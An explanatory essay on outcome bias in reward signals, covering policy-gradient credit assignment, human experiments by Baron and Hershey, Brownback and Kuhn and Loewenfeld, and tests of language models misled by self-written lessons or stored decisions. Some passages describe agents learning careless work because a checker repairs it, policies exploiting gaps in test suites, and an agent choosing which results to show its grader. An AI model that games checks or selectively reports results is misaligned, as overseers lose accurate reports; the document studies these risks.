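# Outcome bias in reward signals that credit agents for luck and for others' mistakes

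## How can a reward credit an agent for someone else's mistake?

Outcome bias is the mistake of rating a decision by its result when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew. Take a doctor who recommends an operation that kills 8% of the people who have it and helps the rest. If the judge knows those odds, and knows whatever else the doctor knew, then hearing that this particular patient died adds nothing to the case for or against the recommendation. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave the term this meaning, and their experiments found that people mark the doctor down anyway. An unbiased judge, as Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, describe the standard, would use only the information available at the time of the decision. (Hindsight bias is a different mistake: thinking, once the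 result is in, that it was more predictable than it was. A judge with the exact odds on paper can avoid hindsight bias and still show outcome bias.)

Developers train AI systems on scores that very often depend only on the outcome. A system can therefore score well after a bad decision because it got lucky, a teammate repaired the damage, an opponent blundered, or the grader made an error. In each case, training reinforces the bad decision.

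### From a result to a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, which is usually a trained neural network. For a language model, an action may be a single token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole message.

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final result of a run, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The score can come from a reward model, which is trained to score outputs in place of a human or a fixed test, or from a verifier, which is an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers moved from reward models towards verifiers. In 2022 and 2023, they typically trained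 language models on single replies of about 500 tokens, using reward models fitted to human preferences. Systems such as DeepSeek-R1 then showed that a model could learn long chains of reasoning when it was scored only on whether its answers to mathematics problems were correct. Developers now train agents that browse the web, call tools and write code over 10 to 100 or more turns, and the reward is often still a single score at the end.

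The standard step from reward to changed behaviour goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In modern notation his rule is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. The reward from the run is $r$, and the baseline $b$ is the expected reward in situation $s$. The last factor is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in that situation. The update multiplies this direction by the reward minus the baseline, so the action becomes more likely if the reward exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short.

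The simplest baseline is the average reward over a batch of runs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Williams's main condition is that the baseline must not depend on the action being judged. Subtracting the baseline from the reward on a single run gives a rough estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action does on average than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. The estimate is rough because the advantage is an average and a single run is only one sample.

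The formula does not record why the run went well. Williams assumed that each of the many small units in his networks received the same reward. Language-model training commonly does something equivalent. According to the textbook, methods without a separate network to predict value give every token of an output the same advantage. Zhang points out that when a long agent run fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. If the run succeeds despite the wrong call, that call gets the same encouragement as the actions that made up for it.

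Credit assignment means working out how much each action or agent contributed to a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its difficulty to delayed, noisy feedback that carries little information about causes. Such feedback makes it hard to tell whether an outcome came from luck or an informed decision.

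### A writer and a checker

In a hypothetical example, a writer agent sends a draft to a checker agent, which repairs what it can and submits the final version. A verifier gives the team 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the trainer uses that number to update the writer. Half of the writer's drafts are careful, and these succeed 90% of the time. The other half are careless but still succeed 60% of the time, because the checker often repairs them.

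The writer's average reward is 0.75, so take that as the baseline. Every run then falls into one of four rows:

| Draft | Final result | Share of all runs | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Success | 45% | +0.25 |
| Careful | Failure | 5% | −0.75 |
| Careless | Success | 30% | +0.25 |
| Careless | Failure | 20% | −0.75 |

The writer earns +0.25 for a careless draft that the checker repairs, the same as for a careful draft that succeeds. Careless drafts account for 30 of every 75 successes, so 40% of the writer's positive rewards reinforce careless work. The writer also receives a penalty for a careful draft in one run in twenty.

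Over many runs, this reward does favour care. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define the advantage of a message in a team of agents as the expected final reward given that message, minus the expected final reward before the agent has chosen one. A careful draft therefore has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15, and a careless draft has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. The reward presumably favours care by less than it would if the checker repaired nothing, since the repairs raise the expected reward of a careless draft to 0.60.

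If the trainer also gives the checker the team reward, the checker earns +0.25 whether it fixes a careless draft or passes along a careful one unchanged. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that treating every step of a successful run as valid lets free-riding go unpenalised. They also warn that in a failed run, a rule that penalises every step after the first error will penalise an agent that was trying to fix that error.

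Real training set-ups resemble this one fairly closely. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), one agent writes code and another writes tests. The team reward is the program's pass rate on a trusted set of unit tests, and each role also has a separate reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that training with only a shared final reward treats two collaborators identically, even if one of them did almost nothing or made the result worse.

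Training on a shared result can still improve a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of one chief executive agent and up to eight specialists, all running on the same network weights. Every token the agents produced received the same collective advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps. These team averages don't show whether each agent learned good habits.

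### Where undeserved reward comes from

Baron and Hershey open their paper with a 1662 complaint by the logician Antoine Arnauld that people censure a wise agent for harm that came about "through chance or through malicious opposition or through unforeseeable circumstances". Arnauld was right to list chance and opposition separately, and undeserved reward divides in much the same way as the undeserved blame he described. A trained agent can receive undeserved reward through chance, the actions and errors of other agents, or errors by whoever grades the result, and these three sources should be kept separate.

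Chance includes events such as a web search timing out or a topic happening to be easy. Nakayashiki (2026) notes in *Lessons from Luck* that, for agents that learn from their own past runs, a sound decision can fail through chance and an unsound one can succeed. Chance is relatively benign because it is redrawn on each run, so an agent can learn the odds but not the result of the next draw.

Other agents' habits tend to persist, so a checker that repairs careless drafts this week will probably repair them next week. Whether it catches the flaw in one particular draft may be luck, but the rate at which it catches flaws is stable, and the writer can come to rely on it. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem in training teams. Opponents cause the same problem. Suppose a game-playing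 agent wins with an unsound attack because its sparring partner always misses the correct reply. Training will teach the agent to keep attacking that way, and the attack will work until the agent meets an opponent that knows the reply.

Other agents can also change. If further training improves the checker until careless drafts succeed 90% of the time, the same as careful ones, the advantage of each kind of draft is zero. The reward then no longer favours care, though careless drafts are as bad as they were before. Williams's analysis assumes that the odds behind the inputs and the rewards stay the same over time. This is reasonable for chance events such as dice rolls, but not for the behaviour of a teammate who is also in training.

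Errors by the grader can recur in the same way. Suppose the final product is a program, and it passes because the test suite has no test for the one case it gets wrong. This is a verifier false positive, a wrong result that the verifier accepts, and the policy can find the same gap again on the next run. The finished program is still broken, whereas a teammate who repairs a careless draft leaves the team with a good result, and the only dispute is over who earned it.

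### Three faults that look alike

People use "outcome bias" loosely for at least three different faults. They need different remedies, so it pays to separate them.

One way is for a judge to overweight the result. A human or language model grader reads the writer's draft with all the information the writer had, is then told that the final version passed, and gives the draft a higher mark because of it. This is outcome bias in the strict sense. The error is in the judge's evaluation, and withholding the result would prevent it. It can't occur with a test suite, which never evaluates the writer's decision.

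A score can also be noisy but fair, which means it is right on average but often wrong about a single run. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, show that this is true of giving every agent the shared team reward. The expected update points toward better team performance, but each agent's update also depends on every other agent's luck. More runs help, as does anything else that reduces the noise.

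The remaining fault is that the score measures the wrong quantity, and more runs only estimate that quantity more precisely. Ben-Gal and Tong give an example in which two agents each answer a question, a router sends out the first agent's answer 80% of the time, and the trainer rewards only the agent whose answer was sent. Suppose both answers are correct. Without the first agent, the system would still give a correct answer, so that agent adds nothing. Yet it receives an average reward of 0.8 because the router picks its answer 80% of the time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes a similar but broader objection to scoring decisions by their realised outcomes. It calls the practice defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

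Whether the writer's reward is merely noisy or measures the wrong thing depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants a team that succeeds with this checker in place, the reward is noisy but fair, because a careless draft does lead to success 60% of the time and the +0.25 for a repaired one is noise around that figure. If the designer wants a writer that does careful work and could be paired with a weaker checker or none, the same reward measures the wrong thing, because it includes the checker's repairs. More data wouldn't fix this, since the success rate for careless drafts would still be 60% after a million runs. The designer could instead use process supervision, which is feedback on the steps or decisions themselves, and have someone mark the drafts directly. But a marker who already knows how the run ended is open to outcome bias in the strict sense.

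## Do people reward luck even when they can see the decision?

People do reward luck even when they can see the decision, and the effect is large. In experiments by psychologists and economists, judges who have every fact the decision-maker had still give different ratings depending on the outcome. This happens even among judges who say the outcome shouldn't count and among judges who must pay to act on their verdicts.

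### Doctors, gamblers and a deck of cards

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical decisions to judge, including the heart bypass with the 8% death rate. The patient is a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of chest pain, and a successful operation would add about five years to his life expectancy. The students rated the doctor's thinking from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that operating and not operating were equally good. Although the question stated the odds, the doctor's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

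Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised ratings by 0.70 points on average. That figure probably understates the bias, because every student rated both versions of each case and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Students rated the two versions equally 46% of the time, the successful version higher 44% of the time, and the failed version higher 9% of the time.

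Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the result, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

People may assume that a doctor knows more than a single percentage, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing else to know. In one, a man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and he learns how the gamble came out whichever he picks. The scale now ran from 30 to −30. Across four such gambles, people who took the riskier option scored 9.91 points higher when it paid off than when it didn't.

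The result of the option the man *didn't* choose mattered too, by 5.03 points on average. When he took the $200, students gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. He got $200 either way, so the students can't have been reacting only to how much money he made.

The oddest of the five experiments paired the better decision with the worse result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students, all in a class on thinking and decision-making, to imagine that a classmate picks card decks for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20. One deck is half red, and the other is a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In two of the versions, the classmate draws from the mystery deck, puts the card back, and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red ones, but not after a red card. So the classmate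 who lost made the better decision.

The students preferred the winner. After two wins, 13 of them became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. (The rest, about half, didn't change their minds.)

The original medical experiment had only 20 students. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer, and everyone had to state the death rate correctly before giving a rating. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Among participants who said that results should not count, d was still 0.64, although the 95% interval is wide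 (0.21 to 1.08).

These values are well above the original's 0.21 to 0.53, but the two sets aren't fully comparable, because the original figures come from pairs of ratings by the same person. Just before rating the decision, everyone also had to state whether the operation had succeeded, as part of the comprehension check, which may have made the outcome harder to set aside. Even allowing for this, the replication leaves little doubt that the bias is real.

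### Paying to punish bad luck

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had people judge with their own money, whereas ratings on a questionnaire cost the rater nothing. They paired a principal with a human agent whose work benefits the principal.

The principal starts with $7 and wins another $6 if a six-sided die lands on one of her winning numbers. She begins with one winning number, and the agent, who starts with $13, can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. The purchases represent his effort. After the computer rolls the die, the principal sees exactly how many numbers he bought and whether she won. She may then take up to $4 away from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she takes away. Both then move on to new, anonymous partners, for 13 rounds in all.

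The die roll gives the principal no new information about the agent. Yet a win reduced the punishment by $0.67, while each extra number the agent bought reduced it by $0.36. Losing therefore increased the punishment as much as buying nearly two fewer numbers. By the paper's measure, principals punished bad luck as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations.

A second group of principals had to choose the punishment before seeing the roll, and they reduced it by $0.57 for each number the agent bought. Brownback and Kuhn describe these principals as twice as responsive to effort, but $0.57 is only 58% more than the first group's $0.36, and the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.08, and 0.13 under a stricter test). There is strong evidence that luck affects punishment, but weaker evidence that it also reduces principals' attention to effort.

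Punishment did change what agents did in the next round. For each dollar they lost, agents who had bought fewer than the maximum bought 0.12 more numbers, while those who had bought the maximum bought about 0.2 fewer. So punishing full effort after an unlucky roll makes an agent try less hard. This punishment is like the penalty the writer in the earlier example receives for a careful draft that happens to fail.

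Brownback and Kuhn tested whether the principals were biased simply because they were upset at losing $6. They recruited 99 outsiders online who had no stake in the die but could spend their own money to punish the agent. A win reduced the outsiders' punishment by $0.28, and each purchased number reduced it by $0.20. By the paper's estimate, a win had the same effect as 1.4 standard deviations of effort, which matches the result for principals. Measured in purchased numbers, the outsiders look somewhat less biased (1.4 numbers, against nearly 1.9 for principals), but they were clearly not neutral.

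People also reward financial agents for luck. In one laboratory task, an agent invested up to 100 points for a principal in an asset that had a one-in-three chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost everything invested. The principal could see how much the agent had invested, and the pair stayed together for five rounds, so she had a practical reason to reward decisions she liked. Agents received 28.8 points on average after a success and 10.5 after a failure. When principals had to set the reward before learning the result, they gave about 19 points whether the investment succeeded or failed.

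In another version, principals first told the agent which investment strategy they wanted. They were more satisfied with agents who ignored the request and got lucky than with agents who followed it and got unlucky.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory, where it is harder to interpret. Brownback and Kuhn cite studies finding that competent but unlucky chief executives were more likely to suffer for market shocks than incompetent, lucky ones, and that outside economic events affected whether politicians won re-election. But shareholders and voters rarely know everything the decision-maker knew, so some of what looks like outcome bias in the field may be a reasonable guess about facts they can't see.

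### Bonuses that favour the worse choice

If good decisions usually turn out better than bad ones, a judge who looks only at results will still favour good decisions on average. Rewarding luck might then be unfair without doing much damage. This reasoning doesn't hold when the worse option usually produces the better result.

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, illustrates this with a politician who must decide whether to build a dike against an unlikely flood. If no flood comes, a voter who judges by results will see the dike as a waste of money. Since floods are rare, the politician may have a better chance of re-election without the dike, even if the same voter would have wanted one beforehand.

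His laboratory experiment, with 282 participants in Toulouse, reproduces the problem with lotteries. An agent picks one of two lotteries and the principal receives whatever it pays. The principal then decides whether the agent gets a €10 bonus. If he doesn't, another agent chosen at random gets it, so withholding the bonus saves the principal nothing. One of Loewenfeld's illustrations has three equally likely states of the world:

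| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Worse lottery | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The better lottery's three prizes are 11, 6 and 1, and the worse lottery's are 10, 5 and 0. Each prize of the better lottery is one higher than its counterpart and just as likely, so anyone who likes money should prefer it, however they feel about risk. But the prizes are assigned to states so that the worse lottery pays more in two states out of three.

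Loewenfeld models a principal who rewards a choice of the better lottery $G$ over the worse lottery $B$ if

$$\lambda\,[v(x^G_s) - v(x^B_s)] + (1-\lambda)\,[V(G) - V(B)] \ge 0$$

The first bracket compares what the two lotteries paid in the state $s$ that occurred. The second compares their values before the draw. The principal's degree of outcome bias is $\lambda$, which ranges from 0, where she looks only at the choice, to 1, where she looks only at the result.

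With the payoffs above taken at face value, the second bracket is 6 − 5 = 1, and the first bracket is −4 in states 2 and 3. In those states the left side is $-4\lambda + (1-\lambda)$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. A principal above that modest threshold pays the bonus for the better lottery in one state out of three and for the worse lottery in two. The agent is therefore twice as likely to get a bonus by choosing the worse lottery, which the principal presumably does not intend.

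In Loewenfeld's experiment, when the worse lottery won more often, the average principal was more likely to reward the agent for picking it. Among principals whose bonuses clearly favoured one lottery, 71% favoured the worse one, even though they picked the better one when choosing for themselves. When Loewenfeld rearranged the payoffs so that the better lottery won in two states out of three, without changing either lottery's prizes or odds, the incentive to pick the worse one disappeared. It was also absent when principals had to decide on the bonus before the draw.

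He estimates that principals put an average weight of 59% on results and 41% on the choice. Most appear to be at one extreme or the other, with about two-thirds judging entirely by results. The biased principals tended to answer quickly and to score low on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer.

Most agents expected the worse lottery to give them better odds of a bonus when it won more often, and if anything they overestimated the principals' bias. Most still chose the better lottery. Economics students and agents who scored high on cognitive reflection were more likely to act on the incentive. It seems people have to think the incentive through before it changes their behaviour, but reinforcement learning can change a program's behaviour without that step.

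Participants in the Toulouse experiment met only once, so a principal might have felt that her bonus couldn't teach the agent anything. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, planned an online follow-up to rule out this explanation. In one condition, each agent stays with a single principal, makes 15 choices for each of four tasks, and learns after every choice whether he got the bonus. This is fairly close to a human trainer shaping a policy by reward. The plan also includes an awareness step, in which principals see a summary of their bonus decisions and the incentives these create, and may then revise the decisions. If principals reward luck by mistake, they should correct it at this point.

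The perverse incentives also appeared online in a broad US sample, both in one-off interactions and when the principal could influence the same agent's later choices. The awareness step did not eliminate them. This time the agents' choices reflected the incentives overall, again mainly because of agents high in cognitive reflection.

### Hiding the result from the judge

In Loewenfeld's laboratory experiment, principals who set bonuses before the draw couldn't react to its result, and their bonuses gave agents strong incentives to pick the better lottery, regardless of which lottery was more likely to win. Hiding the result is the most reliable remedy for outcome bias in these experiments, but people don't choose it for themselves.

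Brownback and Kuhn let one group of principals, who could see the agent's effort, choose whether to look at the die before setting the punishment. Looking early gained them nothing, because they would learn the result at the end of the round anyway. When looking was free, about 90% looked. When it cost 25 cents, 30% paid. When the experimenters offered them 25 cents to look, 70% looked, fewer than when it was free, which is hard to reconcile with any consistent value for the information.

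Principals who could choose whether to see the die weren't more careful either. Each number the agent bought reduced the punishment they gave by only $0.07, compared with $0.36 for principals who always saw the die. Outsiders with the same choice were less likely to look, but 72% still did when it was free and 22% did when they had to pay.

Agents understood the value of this information better than principals did. In another treatment, the agent saw the roll first and decided whether to show it to the principal. Agents revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. When showing a win cost them 25 cents, 64% paid. Paying was worth it on average, because principals punished agents $0.44 less for wins they saw than for wins they didn't see. Principals punished hidden losses about as much as visible ones, perhaps because they suspected that a hidden roll was a loss.

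So neither the judge nor the agent should decide what the judge sees. Whoever designs the evaluation has to withhold the result. An AI agent that writes its own progress report for a human grader would be in much the same position as the agents who could choose when to show the die, so a designer who wants unbiased marks would have to keep the result out of the report.

Hiding the result also has a drawback when the agent knew things that the judge doesn't, because the result may be the best clue to them. When nobody can hide the result, as in a malpractice suit, Baron and Hershey suggest reanalysing the decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. They are not optimistic that warning people would be enough, since many of their subjects already agreed that results were irrelevant.

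### Why people do it

Disappointment can't be the main reason people punish bad luck, because the outsiders in Brownback and Kuhn punished it even though they neither won nor lost anything on the die. People reading about an imaginary bypass patient also punished bad luck. Disappointment may add to the effect, since a win cut principals' punishments by 33% and outsiders' by 26%, but the two groups came from different populations and faced different stakes.

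Envy doesn't explain these results any better. It could lead a principal who lost the $6 to punish the agent for now being richer than she is, but principals who had won, and so were richer than the agent, still spent money to punish him, taking $0.40 on average. The outsiders were poorer than the agent however the die landed, so envy would give them a reason to punish him after either outcome. And in Loewenfeld's experiment some agent gets the bonus in any case, so withholding it from one doesn't narrow the gap between the principal and agents in general.

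Baron and Hershey proposed that a result makes the arguments it supports more salient, so that after a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a more important reason not to operate. They tested this by asking 41 students to rate the importance of reasons for and against each decision. When a doctor had chosen surgery, a good result raised the importance of reasons in favour relative to reasons against. The effect was absent when the patient had made the same choice and when the decision was about diagnostic tests, although outcome bias appeared in all three cases. In the gambles, the importance ratings shifted with the result the man got but not detectably with the result he had passed up. Salience probably explains part of outcome bias, but only in some cases.

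People may also treat luck as a sign of character. One of Baron and Hershey's subjects wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". To measure such beliefs, Brownback and Kuhn showed 100 people one round of the die game and paid them for correctly guessing the agent's average effort over all 13 rounds. A winning roll raised the guess by 0.16 purchased numbers, even though the guessers could see how many numbers the agent had bought in that round.

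Brownback and Kuhn suggest that observers count the same evidence twice. A win is a rough clue to how much the agent bought, so it adds nothing once the observer knows the exact amount. In their worked example, an agent's average $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 4, and in each round he buys one of the two nearest whole numbers. Someone who sees him buy two should estimate his average at 2, whether he won or lost. Someone who treats the win as a separate clue also weights each possible average by $(1+\theta)/6$, the chance that such an agent wins. That observer's estimate is about 2.06 after a win and, by the same reasoning, 1.94 after a loss.

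The resulting gap of 0.11 is not far from the 0.16 in the data. The fit is loose, though, because the gap in the data was widest for agents who had bought either nothing or the maximum, where the gap in the example is narrowest.

A larger problem is that these beliefs look too weak to account for the punishment. A winning roll had about a third of the effect of a purchased number on guesses about the agent's character, but 1.4 times the effect of a purchased number on outsiders' punishments. If outsiders had punished only according to their beliefs about the agent's usual effort, luck should have mattered roughly a quarter as much as it did. This comparison is rough because the guessers and the punishers were separate groups. Brownback and Kuhn are right that biased beliefs are one driver of the punishment, but these beliefs are probably not the largest driver.

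The remaining explanation is something like habit. In ordinary life, people judging a decision seldom see all of it, and the result is some evidence of its quality, so "bad result, bad decision" is a useful rule. Baron and Hershey think people keep applying it where it no longer holds. Brownback and Kuhn consider a version of the same idea, that principals respond as if effort were hidden, which is the more familiar situation. Habit fits Loewenfeld's finding that the quick, less reflective principals were the most biased. It also explains why people with nothing at stake behave so much like people who have just lost money.

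The failure of the awareness step is hard to explain on this account, at least if the habit is a mistake that people would correct once they noticed it. Some people may not consider it a mistake. When asked, most of Baron and Hershey's subjects rejected the use of results, but a few defended it, one because "the outcome is the most vital thing" where life is at stake. A judge who holds that view has no reason to revise her ratings after seeing a summary of them.

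## Do language models judge decisions by their results too?

Language models sometimes judge decisions by their results, but some do this much more than others. The strongest current models show little sign of it in the most relevant tests so far, while several others abandon a good decision after one piece of bad luck. A single misjudged result can affect many later decisions, because developers use models to grade other models and to write notes that an agent reads before its next run.

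### A lesson written after bad luck

Some agents learn without changing their network weights. After each run, a model writes and stores a short lesson, and the agent reads stored lessons before later runs. ReasoningBank, a 2025 system of this kind, gives the model different instructions for successful and failed runs. After a failure, the model is told to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, but there may be nothing to prevent if the run failed by chance.

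Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons lead agents away from good decisions. The experiment has 256 invented settings, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that can do it. In logs of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. The tools cost the same, and the gap is wide enough that one more success or failure can't change which is better.

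For each setting, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run, in which an agent used the better or the worse tool and then succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from the run, using ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with access to the log, the previous result and one saved note. The note was either the lesson or a substitute, such as an irrelevant fact about the task.

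After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With the irrelevant note they did so 0.4% of the time, and the rate was the same with a lesson written from a success. All of them had the same log and knew about the failure, so the bare result hardly affected their choices. To isolate what the lesson adds, Nakayashiki compares the effect of a failure with and without it:

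$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The first bracket is how much more often models with the matching lesson chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success. The second is the same difference for models with the irrelevant note. The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points.

The lesson caused harm only when it accompanied a report of a failure. When models read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. In three examples printed in Nakayashiki, the lesson is to switch tools if an error occurs during a run, but the model applies this to its first choice in the next run. Some of the harm may therefore come from the model misapplying reasonable advice.

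Good luck had almost no such effect. After a lucky success of the worse tool, models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This may be because the failure instruction is worded as if something was wrong with the run, whereas after a lucky success the log still shows that the other tool is better. The scripts also differ in that the agent gives a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Lucky successes may still mislead other agents. These models had hundreds of past runs to check the lesson against, and an agent without such a log might have little besides the lucky success to go on.

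The 11.2-point effect also overstates how often models made a clear mistake. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in the half of the settings where the log stated that failures are independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half without that statement. A model that doesn't know failures are independent may reasonably suspect that a tool that just failed is still broken. The lesson gave it no new evidence for that suspicion, but switching tools isn't clearly wrong.

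The average also hides large differences among the 11 models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions behind the calculation. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, which did not pass the study's stricter statistical test. The effect was clear in the remaining six. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each of these chose the worse tool after the better one failed, with the original lesson and with lessons from two rewritten instructions:

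| Model | Original lesson | Instruction with a note on judging decisions | One instruction for both results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

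Each model read only its own lessons, so it's unclear whether the weaker models write worse lessons or read them less critically. Mentioning the worse tool doesn't explain the difference, since Opus named that tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures and never switched to it, while Grok never named it and still switched in 10.5% of cases. One of Opus's lessons describes the failure as "expected variance".

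Nakayashiki also tried a saved note that ordered the model to use the worse tool every time. Kimi K3 never chose that tool in 1,024 answers, and Grok did so four times, but both were vulnerable to lessons they had written themselves. A developer who tests an agent's memory only with planted commands would miss this problem.

### Rewriting the instruction

The first rewritten instruction adds three sentences. In them, the writer is asked to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, warned that a single outcome doesn't settle this, and allowed to recommend a change of course only if the decision was unsound. Across all 11 models, the added sentences cut choices of the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Baron and Hershey proposed much the same exercise for people judging decisions, and doubted that a warning would be enough.

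The second version uses the same instruction after successes and failures, and tells the writer to say so if nothing about the task needs to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. Because this version makes two changes, the experiment can't show which one lowered the rate. Among the six models in the table, the second version clearly helped all but Mistral Large 4, while the three added sentences clearly helped only Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

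Both remedies could make an agent too slow to learn. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so "change nothing" was always good advice after the better tool failed. If a tool had broken permanently, a writer reluctant to draw conclusions from one failure might leave the agent using it, but Nakayashiki did not test this.

The experiment is also much simpler than real agent work. A model read one lesson, once, and named one of two tools without running it. Real agents accumulate many lessons and face more options, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The experiment doesn't measure how often real agents face choices like those in its 256 settings.

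### Decisions copied from past cases

An agent's memory may hold past decisions as well as lessons. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide refund, warranty and insurance requests after being shown similar past cases. The "outcome" of a past case is the recorded decision, not how it later turned out, so following it isn't outcome bias in the strict sense. The related risk is that a model will treat a mistaken decision as correct because it is on file.

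The study used 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, all of them close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Yao and colleagues showed the model three near-copies of the request, each with facts that called for denial and a recorded decision. When the recorded decisions were denials, DeepSeek never approved the guest's request in six attempts. When the researchers changed the decisions to approvals and left the facts alone, it approved the request in all six attempts.

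Across all the requests, the same change raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points for DeepSeek, 28.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yao and colleagues found no clear shift toward the recorded decisions for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With a second set of near-copies, Sol shifted 7.9 points away from the recorded decisions.

Following precedent on a close call can be sensible, since past decisions may show how a company reads its own rules. It is harder to justify when the model has been told to disregard those decisions. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect only from 39.0 to 29.1 points. Telling it that the decisions might be wrong, and that the written criteria decide, reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

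Errors in stored decisions can also spread to new ones when past cases are selected automatically. Yao and colleagues used a keyword search to select cases from a store of 780, then reversed every stored decision. DeepSeek's approvals shifted 24.9 points toward the reversed decisions, and 15.6 points even when the store held no near-copies of the current request.

For human judges, the most reliable remedy was to hide the result. Hiding the decisions recorded in past cases stops a model from copying them, but the facts of those cases still affect its choice, in the opposite direction. All six Claude and GPT models approved requests *less* often when shown past cases whose facts called for approval than when shown cases whose facts called for denial, by 13 to 41 points. A complaint about ten minutes of hot water may look minor next to one from a guest who had no running water at all. The models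 may be judging the request as weaker by contrast, or noticing that it lacks a relevant fact, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

These figures are for unusually difficult requests, which the researchers chose because DeepSeek wavered on them. The researchers also wrote the past cases with an AI assistant, so the effect could be quite different in a real company's records.

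### Hindsight in older and newer models

The earliest evidence suggested that models might judge decisions by their results even more than people do. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One tested how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility and, according to Nakayashiki's summary, hindsight affected the models much more than it affected people.

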